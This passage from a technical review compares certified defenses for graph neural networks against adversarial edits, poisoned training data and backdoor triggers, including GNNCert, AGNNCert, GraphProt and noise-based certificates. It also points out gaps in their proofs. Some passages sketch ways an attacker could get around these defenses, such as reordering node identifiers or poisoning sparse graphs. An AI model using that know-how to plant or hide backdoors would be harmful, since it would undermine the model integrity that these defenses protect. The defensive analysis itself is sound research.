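In a separate test on node classification, Xia and colleagues treated each node's neighbourhood as a small graph and applied a published attack that changed at most five edges. The accuracy of an ordinary GNN fell from 76% to 2%, while GNNCert's was 68% on the same altered graphs. Xia and colleagues do not describe tailoring the attack to the vote, and an attack that was tailored to it might lower GNNCert's accuracy below 68%.

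### When the attacker adds nodes

Under edge division, a new fake account with 20 connections can alter 20 votes. Xia and colleagues therefore sketch a division of nodes, in which each node belongs to only one subgraph, so adding or deleting a node affects one vote. On MUTAG, this gave a certified accuracy of 59% when the attacker could add or delete one node along with any of its edges. This is a weak result, because about two thirds of MUTAG's molecules belong to the larger class. A classifier that always chose that class would have a higher certified accuracy against any attack.

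Dividing nodes loses much more information than dividing edges, which keeps every edge in some subgraph. Node division drops every edge whose ends fall in different groups, or about 29 in 30 edges when there are 30 groups. It does not work at all for node classification, because the node to be labelled appears in only one subgraph and receives only one vote.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) solves the problem for node classification by giving edges a direction. It treats the connection between Ada and Ben as two edges, one carrying messages from Ada to Ben and the other from Ben to Ada. A hash of the sender's identifier picks the subgraph, so all of a node's outgoing edges go to the same one. Every subgraph still contains every node, and Ada receives a vote in each. A fake account that connects to her can send messages in one subgraph and only receive them in the others, so it can change at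 most one of her votes, however many connections it has.

Graph classification needs another step, because the readout pools all the nodes and would pick up a fake account's features even in subgraphs where the account sends no messages. Li and Wang therefore remove from each subgraph all nodes that belong to other groups. To make up for some of the lost connections, they add one blank node that receives an edge from every remaining node. Apart from this node, the result is much like Xia and colleagues' division of nodes.

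Their theorem for graph classification uses the same vote margin as before. Let e be the number of edges that the attacker adds or deletes between existing nodes, v the number of nodes added or deleted, and x the number of nodes with edited features. The voting classifier keeps its label if

e + v + x ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋.

The edges of an added or deleted node do not count towards e. For a trigger on existing nodes, the construction supports a stronger guarantee than the formula gives. Only subgraphs that contain a trigger node can change, so a trigger of T nodes can change at most T votes, even if it alters all T(T−1)/2 possible edges among its nodes and the nodes' features.

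Li and Wang also apply their analysis to edge division. A new node with d edges is isolated in all but at most d subgraphs, and an isolated node sends no messages, so they conclude that it can change at most d votes. This argument works for node classification but has a gap for graph classification, because an isolated node still enters the readout, where extreme features could change every vote. The bound holds if the defender drops isolated nodes from each subgraph, but their proof omits this step.

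### What node division costs

The next table gives Li and Wang's accuracies for models trained on clean data, without an attack. The undefended model is a graph convolutional network. Their MUTAG dataset has 4,337 molecules and is not the 188-molecule set that Xia and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average edges | No defense | Edge division | Node division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
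| AIDS | 16 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | 30 | 31 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| PROTEINS | 39 | 73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DD | 284 | 716 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Certified accuracy was about 60% for ten changes, and with more subgraphs some certificates reached 25 changes. The two divisions performed about equally against changes to edges alone. The gain was largest when the attacker could change both edges and features. On PROTEINS, both of Li and Wang's divisions certified up to 15 changes, while GNNCert's combined division certified up to seven. Li and Wang suggest that each of GNNCert's 900 subgraphs contains too little information, since most of its nodes have neither edges nor features.

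These small losses of accuracy are surprising because each subgraph keeps so little of the graph. With 30 groups, an average PROTEINS subgraph under node division has 1.3 of the graph's nodes and almost none of its edges, yet accuracy does not fall. The features of single nodes must be nearly enough to classify these proteins. An average AIDS molecule has fewer nodes than there are groups, so at least 14 of its 30 subgraphs contain only the added blank node, and those subgraphs always cast the same vote.

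The Twitter graphs would be a harder test. Their only node feature is the number of connections. Dividing a network of 63 accounts into 30 subgraphs would leave about two accounts in each and keep only about 33 of roughly a thousand edges in total. A classifier could hardly recognise a fake account from subgraphs this small, even if the certificate were large.

Li and Wang also ran tests on Big-Vul, a collection of 18,103 C and C++ functions, where the task is to find vulnerable code. Accuracy fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, although always answering "vulnerable" would score about 0.60. Edge division certified predictions against up to 24 changed edges. Testing took 65 seconds instead of 2.3, close to the 30-fold increase expected with 30 subgraphs.

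Node classification uses much larger graphs, and the defense can certify predictions against many more changes. On four networks with between 3,000 and 20,000 nodes, certified accuracy was about 70% for 200 changes. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, the defense certified predictions against up to 50 changed edges and nodes, and accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

### What the proof assumes about identifiers

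Both defenses assume that the attack does not change the identifiers of existing nodes. An ordinary GNN gives the same answer however one numbers the nodes, but these voting classifiers do not. In the example with three subgraphs, suppose Ada and Eve swap identifiers and nothing else changes:

| Subgraph | Ada is 1, Eve is 5 | Ada is 5, Eve is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada–Ben, Ada–Eve | Ada–Dan, Ada–Eve |
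| 2 | Ada–Cleo | Ada–Ben |
| 3 | Ada–Dan, Ben–Cleo | Ada–Cleo, Ben–Cleo |

All three subgraphs are different, so all three votes could change, even though the attacker has not changed any edges. An attacker who can reorder the nodes could try many orders and keep one that produces the desired label. The certificate for the original order does not apply to the new one.

Letting an attacker choose a new node's identifier is much less dangerous. Under node division, the attacker can then decide which vote to corrupt, but the proof already covers the worst choice. It becomes dangerous if the system numbers nodes by their position in a file, because inserting one node near the top renumbers all those below it.

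Permanent account numbers issued by a platform satisfy the assumption, but graphs built from a file the attacker supplies may not. Li and Wang note that rewriting source code can change many node numbers and edges without changing what the program does. They raise this as an obstacle to comparing pairs of programs, but it applies equally when a vulnerability or malware detector examines a single program.

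Numbering the nodes by a graph property, such as their number of connections, would not solve the problem, because one added edge could change the order and move many other edges to new subgraphs. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) gives a different reason to keep the hash independent of structure and features: an attacker might reverse-engineer it. The moved edges are a more serious concern for the proof, since the bound holds even against an attacker who knows the hash function.

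The published tests show only that the choice of order rarely matters when no attacker is searching for a harmful one. Xia and colleagues got the same 92% on MUTAG when they wrote the larger identifier first. Li and colleagues found fairly stable results across different node orders and left order-independent certificates to future work.

### Why the proof covers triggers

Xia and colleagues, like Li and Wang, study attackers who alter a test graph to fool a clean model. Their proofs make no assumption about how the base classifier learned, so they also cover backdoors. A trigger in a test graph is a set of changed edges, edited features or added nodes, and it can affect only a limited number of subgraphs. The bound is calculated for the worst case, where every affected subgraph's vote switches to the strongest rival class, which is the most damage a backdoor can do.

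Suppose a backdoored base classifier labels the subgraphs of Ada's clean network, and "fake" beats "genuine" by 25 votes to 5. If "fake" wins ties, edge division certifies that the label will not change when up to ten pairs of accounts are linked or unlinked. A trigger that rewires the links among up to five existing accounts changes at most ten pairs, so it cannot turn the label into "genuine", even if the model has learned the trigger perfectly. If the trigger also edits features, the defender needs the combined division or node division. Triggers made of new nodes, such as those of UGBA and DPGBA, require node division.

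The proof does not guarantee that a backdoored model will produce a vote of 25 to 5. All the accuracies above come from models trained on clean data. If the defender trains on subgraphs of poisoned graphs, every piece of a poisoned graph carries the target label, including pieces that contain little or none of the trigger. That could make the votes on clean graphs less decisive and the certificates smaller. Li and Wang acknowledge that a backdoored model may narrow the gap between the top two labels, and leave the problem to future work. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* applies the same hash division to the training graphs instead.

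## Two voting defenses tested on backdoored models

Two teams successfully backdoored graph classifiers and then tested how well a vote over parts of the test graph defended them. One team worked on models that many parties train together, and the other on models that the defender can only query.

### A backdoor planted by a few participants

In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model together while keeping their data private. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients, each trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results.

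A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning only its own graphs. In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*, Yuxin Yang and colleagues simulated 40 clients, or 20 for the small MUTAG dataset. A fifth of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their graphs, so about a tenth of all training graphs carried a trigger. A trained generator picked the four most important nodes in each graph and fitted the trigger's edges and features to them. At test time, the attackers connected all four nodes to one another. The backdoored models gave the target label to 78–99% of the triggered graphs and lost at most three percentage points of clean accuracy.

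Further training did little to remove the backdoor. On BITCOIN, a set of transaction graphs, another 200 rounds of training on only clean graphs lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 95%.

### Dividing edges and features together

The defense is applied to a trained model and does not change how it is trained. Like GNNCert, it uses a hash function to divide the test graph, by default into 30 subgraphs. It assigns each edge to one subgraph, and does the same with each node's features. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes but only its own edges, and the features of nodes assigned to other subgraphs are set to zero. Yuxin Yang and colleagues describe the subgraphs as sharing neither nodes nor edges, although they do share the nodes, just not the nodes' features.

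Take Ada's network again, with identifiers 1 to 5, three subgraphs, and remainders in place of a real hash function:

| Subgraph | Edges | Nodes that keep their features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada–Ben, Ada–Eve | Cleo |
| 2 | Ada–Cleo | Ada, Dan |
| 3 | Ada–Dan, Ben–Cleo | Ben, Eve |

Changing one edge, or one node's features, alters one subgraph and so at most one vote. GNNCert's combined division gives the same maximum guarantee but needs 900 subgraphs instead of 30. Yuxin Yang and colleagues write that GNNCert cannot handle both kinds of change at once, but the combined division does. In both designs, each vote is based on very little information. In subgraph 1, neither edge touches the only node with features, so message passing carries nothing useful. With 30 subgraphs, only about one edge in 15 is in the same subgraph as the features of at least one of the nodes it connects.

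The theorem for clean graphs uses the vote-margin bound from the previous section, with the correct rounding. If the bound for a graph is m, no trigger that makes up to m changes can alter its label. A change is one added or deleted edge, or one node with edited features. The proof treats the trained model as fixed, so it holds however many clients were malicious. A second theorem shows that the bound is tight, as it is for GNNCert.

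A trigger that rewires T existing nodes and edits their features can make up to T(T−1)/2 + T changes, which is 10 for the four-node trigger in the experiments, 15 for five nodes and 21 for six. When all 30 votes agree, the certificate covers up to 14 or 15 changes, depending on how ties are broken. That is enough for a four-node trigger, and for a five-node trigger if the limit is 15. The certificate does not cover new nodes, because an added node would appear in all 30 subgraphs.

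### Certified accuracy on six datasets

Yuxin Yang and colleagues tested the defense on models they had backdoored with their own attack. The next table describes the datasets. Its last column gives the score a classifier would get by always choosing the largest class, calculated from the number of test graphs in each class.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Average edges | Accuracy, no attack or defense | Always the largest class |
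|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 15 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| MUTAG | 18 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PROTEINS | 38 | 70 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| DD | 208 | 519 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| COLLAB | 73 | 2,337 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| RDT-M5K | 208 | 228 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Certifying against 20 changes requires at least 40 subgraphs and covers a trigger of up to five nodes if the attacker may also edit features. Certified accuracy against 20 changes was close to the accuracy without an attack in some cases and moderately lower in others. The gap was large on MUTAG and PROTEINS, which Yuxin Yang and colleagues attribute to the base classifier mislabelling too many subgraphs because it was trained only on complete graphs.

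On BITCOIN, certified accuracy against 13 changes was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50. No graph was certified against more than 13 changes with 30 subgraphs, or more than 23 with 50. These certificates are large for graphs with about 14 edges, but the accuracies are poor. The test graphs are split evenly between two classes, so a classifier that always predicted the same class would have a certified accuracy of 50% against any number of changes.

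The small size of the graphs may explain this. If the hash function spreads the nodes and edges of an average BITCOIN graph evenly over 50 subgraphs, about 28 subgraphs receive neither an edge nor any features. These blank subgraphs are identical, so the base classifier gives them all the same label, which wins the majority vote. The graph's label is therefore very hard to change, but it has little to do with the transaction, because blank subgraphs from different transactions differ only in their number of nodes. With 30 subgraphs, about 11 are blank, so more of the vote depends on subgraphs with some content.

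Yuxin Yang and colleagues tried to improve the base classifier by having the honest clients train it further on subgraphs of their own graphs. They divided each training graph into 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 parts and took one subgraph from each division. Certified accuracy rose significantly on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS but fell on the three datasets with larger or denser graphs. They suggest that the model could not learn to give the same label to a large, dense graph and to its much sparser pieces.

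The strength of the attack had less effect on certified accuracy, which was similar when 10% or 20% of the clients were malicious and slightly lower at 30%. Larger triggers in training also reduced it slightly.

### A certified backdoor accuracy of zero

Yuxin Yang and colleagues introduce certified backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered test graphs that the voting classifier provably gives the target label. It was zero on all six datasets, for every number of subgraphs, share of malicious clients and trigger size they tried. They conclude that the defense fully mitigates their attack.

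The word "provably" adds less here than it does for clean graphs. The theorem behind the measure only restates the voting rule, that a triggered graph evades the defense if and only if the target label wins the vote. Because the division is fixed, repeating the vote on the same graph always gives the same result, but the theorem covers no other trigger. Certified backdoor accuracy is therefore a measured attack success rate for one set of triggered graphs. The theorem for clean graphs does cover other triggers, but its bound on errors is far above zero. With 30 subgraphs, it does not rule out that some trigger of 13 changes could cause errors on up to 56% of the BITCOIN graphs, including those that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

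The test also used only graphs on which the attack had succeeded without the defense. The vote could have given the target label to some of the remaining triggered graphs, which limits what can be concluded about the attack success rate over all of them:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defense | Certified backdoor accuracy, selected graphs | Highest possible success over all triggered graphs | Correct labels, selected graphs |
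|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| PROTEINS | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| DD | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| COLLAB | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| RDT-M5K | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The fourth column is one minus the second. Even its highest values are far below the success rates without the defense, so the vote stopped most of these attacks.

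The last column adds no information for the first four datasets, although Yuxin Yang and colleagues read it as evidence that the defense also preserves accuracy. These datasets have only two classes, so a graph from the non-target class that does not receive the target label must receive the correct one. A classifier that never gave the target label would also have a certified backdoor accuracy of zero and a perfect score in the last column. On BITCOIN, where the target label is "licit", it would label every transaction illicit. The certified accuracy of 58% with 50 subgraphs suggests that the voting classifier is only slightly better than this. COLLAB, with three classes, and RDT-M5K, with five, provide better evidence because the vote usually restored the correct label.

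The attack was also not designed to defeat a vote. Its generator learned triggers that work on whole graphs, and dividing a graph scatters the trigger's edges and features over many subgraphs. A malicious client who expected the division could instead poison sparse or even blank graphs to teach the model to give fragments the target label. The certificate would still be valid, but it could protect the attacker's target label.

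### Defending a model through queries alone

*GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) assumes even less access. In its scenario, a company has bought a graph classifier from an outside provider, which may have planted a backdoor during training. The company can only submit graphs and read the labels, and cannot inspect or retrain the model.

GraphProt first tries to remove suspicious nodes from the test graph. It splits the nodes into two groups twice, once by their connections, using spectral clustering, and once by their features, using a Gaussian mixture model. Each time it treats the smaller group as anomalous, since a trigger is assumed to occupy only a small part of the graph. It then deletes the nodes that were in the smaller group both times.

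From what remains, it draws several subgraphs, by default five, in one of three ways:

- Random sampling draws 20% of the nodes at random and keeps the edges among them.
- Topology sampling clusters the nodes by their connections and draws one node from each cluster, so that the sample represents every part of the graph. With five subgraphs, the number of clusters is a fifth of the number of nodes, so each sample again contains about 20% of them.
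- Topology-feature sampling does the same and then sets a random 20% of the features to zero.

The model labels each subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins.

A molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms, so a 20% sample contains three of them and cannot include a whole five-node trigger. Most samples will include at least one trigger node, so the defense relies on a partial trigger not activating the backdoor.

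### How far attack success fell

Yang, Lai and colleagues tested three attacks, all with five-node triggers. They ran GTA against three types of GNN and the other two, SBA and Motif, against one. Motif designs its trigger from statistics on small recurring subgraphs. The next table shows their results averaged over six datasets: AIDS, ENZYMES, DHFR, NCI1, PROTEINS and COLLAB. In the last three columns, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an undefended model trained on clean data.

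| Attack | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, backdoored model, no defense | Random sampling | Topology sampling | Topology-feature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 16% | 94% | 21% / 3.8 | 16% / 3.5 | 17% / 6.4 |
| SBA | 6% | 73% | 21% / 5.0 | 12% / 3.5 | 19% / 6.0 |
| Motif | 8% | 90% | 20% / 3.4 | 15% / 2.7 | 18% / 6.2 |

Poisoning alone accounts for between one and just over two points of the lost accuracy.

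Relative to the undefended backdoored model, GraphProt cut attack success by between 71% and 84%, depending on the attack and the sampling method.

Topology sampling gives the best balance overall. It reduces GTA's success rate to the level seen on a clean model, where GTA's optimised triggers succeed about one time in six. SBA and Motif still succeed nearly twice as often as they do on a clean model, so some of the backdoor's effect probably survives the vote.

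Dropping features helps mainly against GTA, and only on some datasets. With the most basic type of GNN, topology-feature sampling cut GTA's success rate on AIDS from 99.8% to 5.8%, compared with 14.2% for topology sampling. On PROTEINS, topology-feature sampling did worse than topology sampling, leaving a success rate of 19.7% compared with 11.2%. It also did worse against SBA on all six datasets, probably because SBA's trigger consists only of edges, so removing features weakens the evidence for the correct label and leaves the trigger intact. The highest success rate under any of the three methods was 27.3%, for GTA on AIDS with random sampling and a different type of GNN.

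GraphProt compares favourably with other defenses, even though two of them use information that it does not. Against the GTA attack, the average attack success rate was 21% with a method that inspects the model's explanations, 30% with one that prunes and retrains the model, and about 40% with voting over randomly perturbed graphs, though voting lowered accuracy by only one point.

These results look better than those of Zhang and colleagues' random subsampling, which reduced a Twitter classifier to chance accuracy unless it had also been trained on subsamples. GraphProt doesn't change the training, and a 20% sample of nodes keeps only about 4% of the node pairs. But it keeps all the sampled nodes' features, which may be enough to classify many molecules and proteins. The tests did not include the Twitter graphs, where each node's only feature is its number of connections.

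Further tests used the GTA attack on the AIDS dataset. Increasing the number of subgraphs from one to as many as 22 lowered attack success and raised accuracy until both levelled off. Larger triggers succeeded more often, and success rose sharply at about eight nodes, half the size of an average molecule. At that size, the assumption that the trigger is the smaller part of the graph no longer holds.

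### What the GraphProt theorem certifies

The published title calls GraphProt certified, but GraphProt's two theorems apply only to random sampling. One theorem covers triggers that change existing nodes, and the other covers triggers that add new nodes.

For existing nodes, suppose the graph has n nodes, the trigger occupies r of them, and each subgraph consists of s random draws with replacement. The chance that a subgraph misses the trigger is

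q = ((n − r) / n)^s.

In the worst case, every subgraph that includes a trigger node switches from the leading label to the runner-up. If their shares of the vote are p₁ and p₂, this cuts the lead by 2(1 − q), so the label survives if

2q > 2 − (p₁ − p₂).

Yang, Lai and colleagues print the condition with 1 instead of 2 on the right-hand side, apart from two small rounding terms. This cannot be right, because for a unanimous vote the right-hand side would be zero, and the defense would be certified against a trigger that covers all but one of the nodes. Their condition for added nodes reduces to the version with 2 when the number of nodes stays the same, so the 1 is probably a misprint.

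The corrected condition certifies even a unanimous vote only if q is above one half. For a 16-node molecule and three draws, q is 0.54 for a three-node trigger and 0.42 for a four-node one, so the certificate covers triggers of at most three nodes. Larger graphs do no better because the number of draws grows with the graph; the limit is still three nodes for 74 nodes and 14 draws. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' certificate, this one covers edited features as well as edges, but it does not cover the five-node triggers in the experiments. All the reductions in attack success above are therefore only empirical, and another five-node trigger might do better against the vote.

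The default number of subgraphs, five, is also too small for a certificate. Even if all five votes agree, they show with 99.9% confidence only that the leading label has at least a quarter of all possible votes.

The guarantee does not cover the filtering step either, so a defender who wants the guarantee has to skip that step. The theorems assume that the samples come from the test graph itself, but GraphProt draws them from the filtered graph, and a small trigger can change what the filter removes. Suppose both clusterings split a network of 15 accounts into the same two groups, one of eight and one of seven. The filter deletes the group of seven. If the attacker adds two accounts that join the smaller group, that group now has nine members, and the filter deletes the group of eight instead. The filtered graphs before and after the attack then have no accounts in common, so limiting the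 size of the trigger no longer limits how many votes can change.

Adding nodes can also violate the proof's assumption that the number of draws is the same before and after the attack, because GraphProt sets that number to 20% of the graph's nodes, rounded down. For example, adding one node to a 14-node graph raises the number of draws from two to three, so the samples are no longer comparable. Fixing the number of draws in advance would solve this.

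Yang, Lai and colleagues calculated certified accuracy for random sampling with 1,000 subgraphs. It was highest when each subgraph contained about 20% of the nodes, at 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, and it approached zero as the share rose to 60%. At 20%, the condition for added nodes cannot hold for a five-node trigger, so these figures can be valid only for smaller triggers. Random sampling's measured clean accuracy on AIDS was about 87%.

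## Certifying training and testing together with random noise

The certificates in the last three sections cover only changes to the test graph. Kato and colleagues aim for the joint certificate, which also covers poisoned training data. Their method adds random noise to both the training graphs and the test graph.

### A thousand models trained on noisy graphs

The noise acts on the adjacency matrix, the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes share an edge. A zero stays a zero with probability β₀ and otherwise becomes an edge. A one stays a one with probability β₁, and otherwise the edge disappears. The defender does the following:

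1. Draw 50 training graphs at random, without replacement.
2. Apply the noise to every node pair in the drawn graphs.
3. Train a GNN on the noisy graphs.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are 1,000 models.
5. For each model, add fresh noise to the test graph and record the label the model gives it.
6. Compute a lower bound on the leading label's share of the vote, and find the largest attack that cannot overturn it.

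The size of an attack is the number of training graphs the attacker poisons and the number of node pairs they change in each of those graphs and in the test graph. One changed pair corresponds to a two-node trigger, and ten correspond to a five-node trigger. The method keeps node features and training labels fixed, and the proof assumes that the attacker does not change them either.

The stated 95% confidence covers a whole test set at once. A defender who has used up the planned number of predictions has to train a new set of models.

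### Why drawing samples is not enough

The first step comes from bagging, a long-established way of combining models trained on random samples of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging protects against poisoned training data, because when poisoned examples are rare, most samples contain none. With samples of 100 images drawn from MNIST's 60,000 training images, bagging achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% against any changes to 100 of the training images. The guarantee covers changed labels and added or deleted examples, but not changed test inputs.

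Graph datasets are often much smaller. MUTAG has only about 150 training molecules, so a sample of 50 contains a third of them. It excludes a given poisoned graph 67% of the time, and two given poisoned graphs only 44% of the time. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if more than half of the samples contain no poisoned graphs, so bagging alone can certify against at most one poisoned graph. With ten poisoned graphs, fewer than 2% of samples exclude them all. Bagging also doesn't protect against the trigger in the test graph, because every model receives that graph as input.

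The noise comes from BagFlip, which Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind random subsampling) designed for any discrete data. BagFlip draws samples as in bagging, then randomly changes features in the drawn examples and in the test input. In distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, it certified 96.5% of test images when the attacker could alter 1.5% of the training images and one pixel in each image. Against backdoors on CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset, its certificates were close to zero.

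BagFlip changes every feature with the same probability. Kato and colleagues argue that edges and missing edges differ in importance, so they change the two with different probabilities.

### How noise limits the effect of a changed pair

This example uses β₀ = 0.8 and β₁ = 0.3, the values that Kato and colleagues use for MUTAG, and assumes for now that the training data is clean. Dan and Eve are not connected, so an edge between them appears in 20% of the noisy copies of Ada's network. If the attacker connects them, the edge appears in 30%. The rest of each copy has the same distribution as before.

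Suppose 80% of the votes are for "fake". In the worst case, the 20% for "genuine" come from exactly those copies in which Dan and Eve are connected. The attack makes these copies more common, so the share of votes for "genuine" rises to 30%, but "fake" still wins with 70%.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, turns this reasoning into a general method. For each possible outcome, meaning one noisy sample paired with one noisy test graph, the defender compares the probability with and without the attack. The defender then assumes the worst case, in which the votes against the leading label come from the outcomes whose probability the attack increases by the largest factor. If the leading label still has a majority under the attack in this case, it keeps its majority for every base classifier that gave it the same share of votes before the attack.

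Suppose the attack adds a edges and deletes d edges in each altered graph, and the sample contains c poisoned graphs. Together with the test graph, that makes c + 1 altered graphs. Let m be the number of changed pairs in them whose noisy value matches the clean graph. The probability of the outcome without the attack, divided by its probability with the attack, is

C^(c+1) × B^m,

where C = ((1−β₀)/β₁)^a × ((1−β₁)/β₀)^d and B = β₀β₁ / ((1−β₀)(1−β₁)).

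Pairs that the attacker did not change have the same probability in both cases and cancel out. The formula therefore doesn't depend on the size of the graph, and the defender can group all outcomes with the same c and m. In the example with Dan and Eve, the ratio is 0.8/0.7 when the noisy copy lacks the edge and 0.2/0.3 when the copy has it.

The defender also needs the probability of each group, which would take far too long to compute by listing outcomes. Kato and colleagues adapt a recurrence from BagFlip. Let T(c, m) be the probability that m changed pairs keep their clean value across c + 1 altered graphs. Then

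T(c, m) = Σⱼ T(0, j) × T(c−1, m−j).

The calculation adds one graph at a time. If the last graph contributes j matches, the others must contribute m − j. Multiplying T(c, m) by the chance that a sample contains c poisoned graphs gives the probability of the group.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) introduced separate probabilities for edges and non-edges, and a calculation independent of graph size, for fixed models under attacks on the test graph. Kato and colleagues extend both to the training data.

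The next table shows the conditions needed for the proof to hold on MUTAG when the attacker adds edges. The figures are calculated from the formulas above for 150 training graphs. Uniform noise means β₀ = β₁ = 0.6.

| Poisoned graphs | Changed pairs in each graph | Vote share needed, uniform noise | Vote share needed, β₀ = 0.8 and β₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (test graph only) | 1 | 67% | 57% |
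| 10 | 1 | 80% | 69% |
| 5 | 10 | 98% | 89% |

### Results against uniform noise

Kato and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on four molecule datasets: MUTAG (38 test graphs), DHFR (152), NCI1 (100) and AIDS (100). They measured only certified accuracy and ran no attacks.

| Dataset | Poisoned graphs | Changed pairs in each graph | Certified accuracy, uniform noise | Certified accuracy, flexible noise |
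|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 10 | 1 | 63.15% | 71.05% |
| MUTAG | 5 | 10 | 15.78% | 55.26% |
| DHFR | 10 | 1 | 18.42% | 40.13% |
| NCI1 | 10 | 1 | 13% | 16% |
| NCI1 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 9% |
| AIDS | 15 | 40 | 0% | 73% |
| AIDS | 500 | 1 | 0% | about 80% |

Flexible noise does better in every row, although some of the gaps are only a few graphs. In the first MUTAG row, it gets 27 molecules correct and certified, compared with 24, and always choosing the larger class would get about 25 correct. The difference is much clearer in the second row, at 21 against 6.

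It is less clear that the gain comes from treating edges and non-edges differently. After noise is added, an edge appears between connected nodes with probability β₁ and between unconnected nodes with probability 1 − β₀. The difference, β₀ + β₁ − 1, measures how much of the structure survives. When it is zero, the noisy graph carries no information about which nodes were connected. Kato and colleagues point out that the attack then has no effect on the model, and they exclude this case.

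They searched in steps of 0.1, so the lowest sum they allowed was 1.1, and all four of their chosen settings have that sum. For uniform noise, the lowest value they tried was 0.6, which gives a sum of 1.2, and they chose it on every dataset. Flexible noise therefore kept half as much of the structure as uniform noise. Halving the difference lets a given vote share withstand roughly four times as many changed pairs, which could account for much of the gain.

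AIDS is the clearest case. Its setting, β₀ = 0.6 and β₁ = 0.5, is almost the same as uniform noise at 0.55, which Kato and colleagues did not try. With one changed pair in each poisoned graph, the average number of poisoned graphs covered rose from 198 to 423. The formulas predict a large effect from a 10% change in the noise, though Kato and colleagues call the improvement remarkable.

The method of choosing the settings also favours weak structure. Kato and colleagues ran a trial with 100 models and picked the setting that gave the largest average certificate on the test graphs. They chose from 36 combinations for flexible noise and four for uniform noise.

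A smaller problem is that the proof doesn't cover the worst case. An attacker with ten changes can add ten edges, delete ten, or mix the two, and the certificate has to hold for the most damaging combination. Bojchevski and colleagues check every combination. To save time, Kato and colleagues check only the one with the largest C, which they take to be the worst case, but at their settings it isn't. On NCI1, their rule selects ten additions. If the training data is clean, a prediction needs a vote share of 79% to withstand ten additions but 82% to withstand ten deletions. A prediction with a share between the two would count as certified, although the proof doesn't cover it. The same happens on the other three datasets, though the gap is smaller for MUTAG and AIDS. The reported certificates may therefore be slightly too large.

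### Do the models use edges?

The settings leave little for a GNN to work with. The next table estimates what the noise does to a molecule of average size.

| Dataset | Edges before noise | Real edges kept | False edges added | Share of noisy edges that are real | Share of all node pairs that are real edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 20 | 6 | 26 | 18% | 13% |
| AIDS | 16 | 8 | 40 | 17% | 14% |
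| NCI1 | 32 | 29 | 320 | 8% | 7% |

An edge in a noisy molecule from the AIDS dataset is only slightly more likely to be real than a pair of atoms picked at random. The noise does not change the node features or the number of nodes, however.

For many AIDS molecules, the certificates show that the edges do not decide the label. With 15 poisoned graphs, 73% of the test molecules were correct and certified against 40 changed pairs. Deleting every edge of an average AIDS molecule takes 16 changes, and moving every edge takes 32. The voting classifier would therefore provably give a certified molecule of average size the same label with all its bonds removed or rearranged. Kato and colleagues deliberately ignore graph size when they report certificates, and describe any excess as surplus robustness. The excess could equally mean that the classifier no longer uses the structure.

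This also explains the last row of the results. The AIDS experiment used 250 training graphs from each of two classes, so 500 poisoned graphs are the entire training set. Bagging cannot help, because every sample then consists of 50 poisoned graphs. The noise still helps, because one changed pair in each training graph and one in the test graph add up to only 51 weakly visible changes per model. A vote share of about 93% is enough to withstand them. The result is valid, but the vote hardly depends on edges in this dataset.

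AIDS is also an easy dataset. *Graph Kernels* (2020) lists accuracies between 98% and 99.7% for eleven methods. MUTAG is not much better as a test of structure. *Rule Based Learning with Dynamic (Graph) Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the dataset's node and edge labels seem to matter more than the shape of the graph, and that results depend heavily on how its few molecules are split.

On NCI1, by contrast, graph structure improves accuracy. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Graphs* (2022), a classifier that ignored edges reached 69.8%, while two GNNs reached 76.4% and 76.9%. With clean training data, flexible noise certified NCI1 predictions against an average of only 1.4 changed pairs, compared with 80 on AIDS, counting wrong and uncertified predictions as zero. Two datasets are not enough to establish a rule, but one would expect this contrast if the method worked by discarding structure.

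A simple control would show how much the models use edges. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) test graph datasets by training on versions with the edges removed, completed or randomised. If performance does not change, they take this as evidence that the edges hold no task-relevant information beyond what is in the features. Kato and colleagues could have run the same procedure at β₀ + β₁ = 1. Any certified accuracy that a model trained at this setting matched would not depend on the edges. A defender could then reach that accuracy with less computation by training one model on the features alone, which would be certified against any number of edge changes.

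### When the attacker also flips labels

Kato and colleagues' certificate applies only to clean-label attacks, in which the attacker plants triggers in training graphs without changing their labels, so it does not cover attacks that flip labels, such as SBA. Some of the same researchers published a clean-label attack on GNNs in 2024.

The gap is serious because the noise does not change the labels. A sample with even one flipped label could not have come from the clean data, so its vote counts as lost in the proof. The defender is then back to the limit of bagging, which is one poisoned graph on MUTAG.

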